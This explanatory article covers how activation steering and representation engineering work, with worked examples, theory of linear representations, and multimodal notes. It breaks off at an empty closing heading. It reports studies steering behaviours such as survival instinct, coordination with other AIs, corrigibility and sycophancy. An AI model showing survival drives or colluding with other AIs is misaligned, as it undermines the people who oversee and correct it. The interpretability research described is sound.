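# Why representation engineering and activation steering work, and whether the explanations extend to multimodal models

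## What representation engineering and activation steering do

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding out how a neural network encodes high-level concepts, such as honesty or refusal, and using the results to monitor the network or change its behavior. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time. The model represents each piece as a long list of numbers, which changes at every stage of the computation. Activation steering is the part of representation engineering that intervenes in this computation, by adding a fixed vector to these numbers while the model runs. Depending on the vector, the model then gives more honest or more flattering answers, or refuses more often. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

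In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert, and asked for its opinion. When they added a vector for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) to the model's activations, the reply began by calling this a great idea. When they subtracted the vector, the reply rejected the idea and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

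It is not obvious why this works. A language model applies billions of weights and many nonlinear steps to its input, so one might expect adding a single vector to its activations to produce gibberish, and a large enough vector does. An explanation has to show why a modest number of examples is enough to find the right vector, and why adding it has roughly the intended effect. The same explanation may or may not hold for models that take in images as well as text.

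### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then converts each token to a number. For example, "cat" might become 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, master's thesis). A lookup table turns that number into a vector, and the model carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an activation has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers.

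Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a row of weights, none of them negative and all of them together summing to 1, which fix how much that token draws on itself and on each earlier token. Stacked up, the rows form the attention matrix A. Attention then gives each token a weighted average of the other tokens' activations, after a linear transformation. (A layer runs several of these "heads" side by side, each with its own A.) The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Neither part replaces the activation. Each adds its output to it:

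h at the next layer = h + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Attention and the MLP both take their input from it, in most models after a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector added at layer 13 is still a term in the sum at every later layer, though a later layer may add something that cancels it.

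After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### From pairs of prompts to a steering vector

The procedure starts with contrastive pairs, two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept under study. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang, with the options (A) yes and (B) no. The researchers fed in each question twice, once with "A" filled in and once with "B", so that the two inputs differed in a single token. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used less closely matched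 inputs. For a concept, they put a text into a template that includes a question about how much of the concept the text contains and ends just before the answer. For a behaviour, such as lying, they compared a prompt that calls for the behaviour with a reference prompt that does not.

Next, the researcher runs the model on both members of each pair and records activations at one layer. Each token has its own activation, so the researcher also has to choose which token to use. Panickssery and colleagues used the answer letter. *L2V-CoT* (2025), a paper on transferring step-by-step reasoning across modalities, uses the final token of the prompt.

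Then comes the extraction of a direction. With N pairs, and h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations with and without the concept, the difference of means is

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) = mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most widely used approach. The main alternative is a principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes applying principal component analysis to the differences between activations. A researcher with labelled examples can also train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

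The same vector v can be used for both reading and steering. To read, one multiplies v and h entry by entry and adds up the products to get the score vᵀh. A high score suggests that the concept is present at that token. Panickssery and colleagues scored the tokens in a reply to a request for help hacking a friend's Instagram account. The words "I cannot help" scored positive on the refusal vector, while the words describing the hacking scored negative.

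To steer, one changes the activation itself while the model is generating:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the concept. The layers after the intervention process the altered activation as usual. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while other researchers also add it at the prompt's positions.

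### A worked example

Suppose that activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and that three contrastive pairs for politeness gave these values:

| Pair | Polite, h⁺ | Impolite, h⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 6) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Mean | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |

The difference of means is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1, which makes scores easier to compare. The polite activations score 6.0, 6.8 and 6.4, and the impolite ones score 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2. The midpoint between the two group averages, 3.9, is a natural threshold.

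A new prompt produces h = (2, 0). Its score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6, so it is classified as impolite. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (2, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6, 3), which scores 6.6 and lies among the polite examples. The component along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) stays at −1.2. In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the components along 4,095 perpendicular directions stay unchanged, at least at the layer of the intervention, which is one reason to hope that steering doesn't change the rest of the content.

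Applying the same α to an activation that was already polite, (5, 4), gives (9, 7), with a score of 11.4. None of the examples scored close to that. Vogels and colleagues object to a fixed steering strength because it can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. When it is too strong, it pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces, which risks incoherent text. Their method sets α separately for each input.

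Principal component analysis gives almost the same direction here if the data include each difference in both orders, such as (5, 2) and (−5, −2). The leading component is then (0.80, 0.60) to two decimals. If the data include each difference in only one order, standard principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first, which removes what the pairs have in common. The leading component is then (0.71, −0.71), nearly at right angles to the politeness direction. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which end corresponds to politeness.

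### Origins, and a recent use

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces arithmetic on a network's internal vectors to work from 2016 that shifted the activations of image generators along a direction for smiling. It also cites a 2022 method that steered language models with added vectors but had to find each vector by gradient descent, a slow process of repeated small corrections. The paper's own method, activation addition, needs no such search. Turner and colleagues ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations on new prompts. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

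Zou and colleagues named representation engineering later in 2023. They combined reading and controlling representations in one programme and applied it to honesty, power-seeking and emotion, among other subjects. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which replaced Turner's single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs. (Many papers cite this work as Rimsky et al. 2024.) The models in these studies are now outdated, but the method has changed little.

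In *The Assistant Axis*, a paper with co-authors at the AI company Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what keeps a chatbot in its role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five instructions. The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the model's default persona. At the middle layer of each model, this difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component of the characters' vectors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The two methods therefore agreed fairly well but not perfectly. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models,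 because the first principal component is not guaranteed to be the direction of interest there.

They then used the direction for both reading and steering. The readings showed that models drifted away from the assistant persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models about their own nature. Adding the direction as a steering vector at every token made models more or less willing to take on another identity, and a strong push away from the assistant end often produced a mystical, theatrical style. They also tried a milder intervention that changes activations only when the score leaves its normal range, and found that it reduced harmful replies without degrading capabilities.

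### How a vision-language model is built

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. The image usually goes first to a vision encoder, typically a transformer pretrained on a large collection of images, often with captions. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. For example, a 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

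These vectors may differ in length from the language model's activations, and their entries mean something different. A projector, often a small MLP, therefore maps each one to a vector that the language model can process, called an image token. Image and text tokens form one sequence, and each layer applies the same attention and MLP weights to both. Some models instead take in the image through extra attention layers, or are single networks trained on text and images from the start.

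Every step of the procedure above therefore has a counterpart here. Image tokens have activations in the residual stream, a contrastive pair can consist of two pictures, and one can add a vector at image tokens, text tokens or both. One can also read and alter the vision encoder's own activations. But the architecture does not guarantee that the projector places a photograph of a dog near the word "dog", or that a direction representing a concept in text represents the same concept in an image.

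### The facts to be explained

Steering vectors can be estimated from little data. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, each from 500 pairs, and then recomputed them from random subsets. With 100 pairs, most of the vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair version, and with 150 pairs, above 0.95. The behaviours that were easiest to steer needed even fewer pairs. These similarities are slightly inflated because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, but they are still far higher than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

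A vector also works on prompts that played no part in making it. Panickssery and colleagues tested theirs on 50 new questions per behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent and added:

| Behaviour | Pairs used | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
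| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The effect also appeared in open-ended answers, not just multiple-choice ones. When GPT-4 graded the 7-billion-parameter model's replies on a ten-point scale, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average grade from 2.82 to 4.70. Steering mostly preserved the model's general knowledge. On a sample from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

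Steering often works best in the middle layers, loosely defined. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects somewhat before the halfway point, around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. Turner and colleagues also report that middle layers are most effective, but their wedding vector already worked at the first layer of GPT-2-XL and peaked at layer 6 of 48. Some of the pattern may come from how researchers measure it. Activations grow in size as they pass through the network, and Panickssery and colleagues compared layers using the same multiplier, which they acknowledge could skew the result.

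Results vary a good deal from concept to concept, and the amount of data does not explain why. Corrigibility had the fewest pairs in the table and one of the largest effects, while sycophancy had 1,000 pairs, and adding its vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer. The reply about dessert, which did change visibly, came from the smaller model, using that model's own sycophancy vector at twice the strength. Results also vary by model. Vogels and colleagues use an index of steering success on which higher is better. Contrastive activation addition at strength 1 scored 0.71 for corrigibility in a small Gemma 2 model from Google and 0.02 in a small Llama 3.2 model. Even when a vector works on average, it shifts the answers to some prompts in the opposite direction.

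## Why a network encodes concepts as directions

One can compute a difference of means for any two sets of activations, whether or not the network encodes the concept as a direction. The resulting vector works on new prompts only if the network shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whenever the concept changes. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do this for high-level concepts.

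The name covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses rather than one. For steering, it helps to separate three:

- **Linear reading:** the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector shows how far the concept is present.
- **Linear effect:** adding a fixed vector moves the output towards the concept, in proportion to the steering strength and without changing unrelated concepts.
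- **Universality:** every concept the network uses works this way.

Being able to read a concept from an activation with a linear probe doesn't guarantee that moving the activation along the probe's direction will change the model's output, since later layers may not use the signal the probe detects. Honesty or refusal can still be both readable and steerable along a direction, even if not every concept is encoded as one.

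### A precise version for the output layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for the last step of the computation. They call the final activation for a context x its embedding, λ(x), and the row of the output matrix for a token y its unembedding, γ(y). The logit of y is the dot product of the two, so

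P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

Park and colleagues define a concept as something one can change in isolation, such as the gender or language of the next word. Each concept has counterfactual pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary either while holding the other fixed. Gender and language are causally separable because the English and French words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

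The hypothesis has two versions. In the unembedding version, γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man), and the difference for every other such pair point in the same direction, γ_W, though their lengths may vary. The embedding version compares contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If two contexts give different odds for the concept but the same odds for every causally separable concept, the difference between their final activations points in a direction λ_W that is the same for every such pair.

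The unembedding version implies linear reading. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a λ(x)ᵀγ_W

where a is a positive number that depends on the word pair. So the same vector γ_W gives the log-odds of the concept for every pair, up to scale. The embedding version implies linear effect. Park and colleagues prove that λ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with the unembedding direction of every separable concept. Adding λ_W to the final activation therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged.

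### Why reading and steering can need different vectors

Suppose that each unembedding vector had two entries, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "King" at (1, 1) and "Queen" at (2, 1). The gender difference is (1, 0) for both pairs, and the capitalisation difference is (1, 1) for both. A dot product with (1, 0) reads gender correctly. But adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "King" over "king" by 1, so it affects capitalisation as well as gender. Changing gender alone requires adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the reading vector and has a dot product of 1 with the gender difference and 0 with the capitalisation difference.

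However, this angle depends on the choice of coordinates. One can multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every embedding by the inverse of A's transpose without changing any of the dot products. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so the loss is the same for every A. Parallel differences stay parallel under this change, but the angles between other vectors can change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. So one can meaningfully ask whether a concept has a direction at the output layer, but the angle between two concept directions means little until one has chosen coordinates.

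Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call the corresponding dot product the causal inner product. In the example, this means moving the gender difference to (1, 0) and the capitalisation difference to (0, 1). The same change of coordinates moves the steering vector (1, −1) to (1, 0), so one vector now serves for both reading and steering. To estimate the right coordinates in a real model, they assume that one concept's value in a randomly chosen vocabulary word gives no information about a separable concept's value. This leads to

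λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. (The assumption leaves one scale per dimension undetermined, and they set all of these to 1 without a principled reason.) With this formula one can build a steering vector from pairs of words, without finding pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one respect.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 27 concepts such as verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair left out of the estimate aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish, estimated from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. When they added the gender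 vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" fell out of the top five.

Most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence because random directions would be nearly perpendicular too. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, also reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

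The experiments support linear reading and linear effect for simple properties of the next word at the output layer. Park and colleagues did not study the intermediate layers, where steering usually takes place. Their theorems also assume parallel differences, so they don't explain why training would produce those differences.

### From constant log-odds to a constant shift

Part of the explanation is that logits are dot products. Suppose that replacing "He" with "She" in a context raises the log-odds of every feminine word over its masculine counterpart by 3 and doesn't change the odds for any separable concept. The shift s in the final activation must satisfy sᵀγ_W = 3, and sᵀγ_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z. If there are as many independent equations as dimensions, they have exactly one solution, which is s = (3, −3) in the two-dimensional example. A concept that always changes the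 log-odds by the same amount must therefore shift the final activation by the same vector, whichever sentence it occurs in.

A similar argument applies to the unembeddings. If the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open, then the unembedding differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the activation from each of those contexts. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to all of those activations.

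Additive changes in log-odds are familiar from Bayes' rule, where each independent piece of evidence for a hypothesis adds a fixed amount to its log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a steering vector the same way, as shifting a concept's log-odds in proportion to the steering strength. They fitted this model to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B on five tests of whether it takes on a given persona, such as a narcissist. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. If steering has a linear effect, then, it is on the concept's log-odds, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases.

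### What gradient descent adds

In real text, the log-odds of a concept usually depend on other concepts. For example, the odds of a feminine word are different after a mention of nurses than of kings. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for an explanation of why concepts are encoded as directions that doesn't require constant log-odds.

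The argument starts from a simplified model of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probabilities for the open concepts depend on the fixed ones, and the values of all the concepts together determine a single word, such as "king" or "queen". The language model has to learn these probabilities through a softmax over dot products, as in a real transformer.

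Their first result is the argument from log-odds. If the odds of a concept are the same in every context that doesn't determine it, the unembedding differences for that concept are parallel, apart from components that don't affect the odds in those contexts. The condition holds when concepts are independent of one another.

Their second result concerns contexts that settle the concept. After a context that calls for a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero. But a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logits grows. The difference vector Δ between "queen" and "king" therefore keeps getting longer during training, and what matters is which way it points. Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that fixes only the feminine value, and f₀ the embedding of one that fixes only the masculine value. The part of the loss that involves Δ is then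 roughly

exp(−Δᵀf₁) + exp(Δᵀf₀)

This is the loss of a linear classifier that separates f₁ from f₀. Many vectors Δ would drive it towards zero, but gradient descent is known to converge in this case on the direction that separates the two examples by the widest margin. (Researchers call such a preference among equally good solutions an implicit bias.) That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, not on whether the pair is "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". So all the differences for a concept end up parallel, even if the log-odds vary.

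When the embeddings can also change, and the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, gradient descent turns f₁ − f₀ towards the same direction too. Reading and steering can then use the same vector in the model's ordinary coordinates, although the output probabilities alone don't require this. This may be why researchers can usually read and steer with the same difference of means, without estimating a causal inner product.

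The proof relies on strong simplifications, including that every combination of concepts corresponds to its own word. The second result covers only the part of the loss from contexts that fix a single concept, and describes the limit of infinite training. The embeddings come from a lookup table with one freely adjustable vector per context, with no attention or layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture. But without layers, their derivation applies only to the final activation.

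In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the predicted alignment was nearly perfect, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97 among word differences, among context differences, and between the two. The representations remained linear when Jiang and colleagues left out some of the contexts or concept combinations, and reasonably linear with fewer dimensions than concepts. They also tested Llama 2, using the same sentences in two languages. The average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. The theory thus supports linear reading and linear effect for yes-or-no concepts that show up in the next word, and the Llama 2 results partly confirm it.

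### A derivation for truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network could come to encode truth as a direction, even though truth, unlike gender, is not a property of the next word. The explanation starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread independently. A model that keeps track of whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better.

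To see how, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. For example, a sequence might pair the capital of France with "Paris", then Churchill's nationality with "British". In each sequence, the two attributes were either both correct or both random, so the best prediction for the second attribute depends on whether the first one was correct.

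The mechanism they found has three steps:

1. Attention adds up contributions from the first subject and its attribute. The subject contributes a vector for the attribute that the model has memorised for it, and the actual attribute contributes its own vector with a minus sign. (There is a similar pair of contributions from the attribute back to the subject.)
2. If the statement is true, these contributions largely cancel. If it is false, they leave a remainder, which makes the activation longer.
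3. Normalisation rescales both activations to the same length, which shrinks everything else in the activation of the false statement.

Without the third step, normalisation, truth would not be linearly readable. The remainders of different false statements point in different directions, so the false statements surround the true ones and no flat boundary can separate the two groups. As a simplification, suppose that all activations share a component of length 3, and that a false statement adds a perpendicular remainder of length 4, for a total length of 5. After normalisation to length 1, the shared component is 3/3 = 1 for true statements and 3/5 = 0.6 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has a linear separator only with normalisation. Normalisation also shrinks the logit of the memorised answer after a false statement,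 which makes the model less confident in that answer.

The direction appeared late in training. When 99% of the sequences were true, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches but developed a linear encoding of truth only after about 7,500. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on sentences in ordinary English, also memorised the facts first and developed the encoding later. With no false sequences, a model with all its weights trained never developed the encoding, so the direction here depends on the mixture of true and false text.

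In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a statement lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Ravfogel and colleagues then added the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11, which tended to raise that probability again.

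Their derivation supports linear reading for one abstract concept and shows how the output can come to depend on that concept, but it doesn't establish that the effect of steering is proportional to its strength. They call the one-layer model a proof of concept and doubt that Llama uses the same mechanism. "Truth" here means only agreement with what the training data most often state.

These derivations don't directly cover ordinary steering, which changes activations halfway through a deep network. Attention and MLPs also begin by taking dot products, since they multiply the activation by matrices, so similar arguments may apply to what each layer passes on, but neither derivation proves this. *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths* (Tian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that the directions are already present in the raw input.

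### Concepts that need more than one direction

None of the derivations supports universality, because each assumes a yes-or-no concept. Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to such cases. It represents a feature like being an animal as a vector, and a concept with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a pyramid. The forum post again objects that the shapes also appear where they shouldn't.

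Days and months are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of one direction per concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that occupy several dimensions and that no rotation can split into simpler, unrelated parts. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then grouped the dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

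The models use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

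A concept laid out on a circle can still be read linearly, because a circle lies in a plane. Two dot products give the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and these determine the angle and so the day. Engels and colleagues found both vectors by fitting a linear map from activations to the points (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day. A single vector is enough to detect a single day. On a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Tuesday's position is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday.

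A single steering vector for "one day later" doesn't work. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Friday to Saturday, so adding it to Friday would move the activation towards Thursday. Averaging over all seven pairs of consecutive days doesn't help, because the steps go once around the circle and add up to zero. A difference of means would therefore find nothing, even though the network encodes the concept in an orderly way. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a plane, but not one-dimensional. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

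It is also doubtful that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if positions between two days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, produced shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which fits seven separate states better than a continuous scale.

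Gupta and colleagues found that time of day lies mostly along its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation of the weekday. Moving it halfway to the next day along the circle hardly affected the predicted hour. They also took the difference between late and early times and added only the part that lies outside that plane, which shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

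## Why contrasting prompts finds a concept's direction, and when it fails

If a network shifts its activations in the same direction whenever a concept changes, subtracting one activation from another should reveal that direction. But two inputs rarely differ in the concept alone. To see what the subtraction picks up, it helps to write an activation as a sum of four parts:

h = common part + concept part + nuisance part + noise

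Both members of a contrastive pair share the common part, which reflects things like the question, its topic and the prompt's format. The concept part is a vector d that is present in h⁺ and absent from h⁻. The nuisance part reflects other properties that may differ within the pair, such as the answer's letter or length. Noise is variation that follows no pattern. Real activations may not split this neatly, but the sum shows what the method relies on.

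### What subtraction and averaging remove

Subtracting h⁻ from h⁺ cancels the common part, however large it is:

h⁺ − h⁻ = d + nuisance difference + noise difference

Closely matched pairs cancel the common part more reliably than two unmatched sets of prompts, where it cancels only to the extent that the sets have the same topics and formats on average.

Averaging over N pairs then shrinks the part of each difference whose direction varies from pair to pair. Suppose that d has length 1 and that each difference also contains a random remainder of length 3, perpendicular to d. A single difference then has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, with d. The average remainder has a length of about 3/√N, so the similarity rises to 0.71 with 9 pairs and 0.96 with 100. This would explain why the vectors in Braun's thesis were nearly the same with 100 pairs as with 500. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues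 (2025) studied the same 36 behaviours in a shorter paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They report that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples have cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another.

Averaging doesn't remove a nuisance that varies with the concept. If the polite texts in a dataset also tend to be longer than the impolite ones, the average difference includes the shift for length. If this shift is perpendicular to d and has length 0.5, the similarity between the difference of means and d levels off at 0.89 as the number of pairs grows. If the shift has length 2, the similarity levels off at 0.45. More pairs from the same source don't help, and the vector still looks stable when one recomputes it from subsets.

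Changing the data fixes this. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) randomly chose, for each multiple-choice question, whether A or B stood for the answer showing the behaviour. The difference between the letters then points one way in about half the pairs and the opposite way in the rest, so it averages out.

Braun and colleagues show how much a vector's direction can depend on how it is built. They used the same questions to build vectors in seven ways. In some, they filled in the answer and recorded the activation at the answer letter. In others, they added instructions or five examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and recorded the activation just before the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet all seven types steered about equally well on average.

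Two people can extract quite different vectors for one concept that steer equally well, because both vectors can contain the concept's direction, d. Suppose that each vector is the sum of d, with length 1, and a nuisance component of length 2, perpendicular to d and to the other nuisance component. The two vectors' cosine similarity is only 0.2, but both move an activation equally far along d. If the nuisance components have little effect on the answer, the vectors steer equally well. Braun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

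### Difference of means and principal components

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer the difference of means. They look for the single vector v that, when added to the negative examples, brings them as close as possible to their positive partners. That means minimising the average of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

This average equals the squared distance between v and the mean difference, plus the spread of the differences around their mean. The spread doesn't depend on v, so the best choice of v is the mean difference. This holds for any set of pairs with finite means. However, the criterion gives equal weight to matching the nuisances and matching the concept, so the mean difference is the best summary of the whole gap between the two sets of activations, whatever causes it. The result also doesn't show whether the model's output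 will change as intended.

Principal component analysis can give a very different answer. Suppose that the first entry of each activation encodes the concept and the second a nuisance, and that four pairs give these differences:

(2, 1.5), (2, −1.5), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5)

The mean is (2, 0), which points along the first axis, as it should. For principal component analysis, the relevant identity is

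average of δδᵀ = mmᵀ + C

where δ is a difference, m is the mean difference and C is the covariance matrix. The uncentred version of the analysis uses the left-hand side. Here the average squared entries are 4 for the concept and 1.25 for the nuisance, so it returns the first axis. The standard version uses only C. As with the politeness pairs, centring removes the shift that all the differences share, so the first entry becomes zero in all four and the analysis returns the second axis, which is the nuisance.

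The uncentred version can fail too. If the nuisance were twice as large, with second entries of ±3 and ±1, its average square would be 5, which is larger than the concept's, so the method would pick out the nuisance instead. The mean would still be (2, 0).

Zou and colleagues use a version that avoids the problem with centring. For behaviours such as lying, they reverse the sign of every second difference. The example then becomes

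(2, 1.5), (−2, 1.5), (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5)

The mean is now (0, 1), so centring leaves the concept intact, and the concept's variance of 4 is much larger than the nuisance's 0.25. For concepts, texts are paired at random, without labels, and each difference is rescaled to length 1. The concept is then stronger in the first text of some pairs and in the second text of others, so its differences average roughly zero and centring again leaves it intact.

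Random pairing requires no labeled texts, except to determine the sign of the resulting direction. But it finds whatever varies most from text to text, which may not be the concept. The question in Zou and colleagues' template probably matters so much because it should make the concept vary more than the topic does. They note that showing the model suitable texts without such a question doesn't guarantee a clear response.

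Other researchers use the same name for different procedures. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two variants. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves half of each difference, once with each sign, and so amounts to the uncentred analysis. The other applies the analysis directly to the differences, which would return the nuisance in the example if the software centres the data, as it normally does. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, pools the positive and negative activations and analyses them without taking differences, so what each pair has in common doesn't cancel and variation in topic can dominate.

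### What the comparisons found

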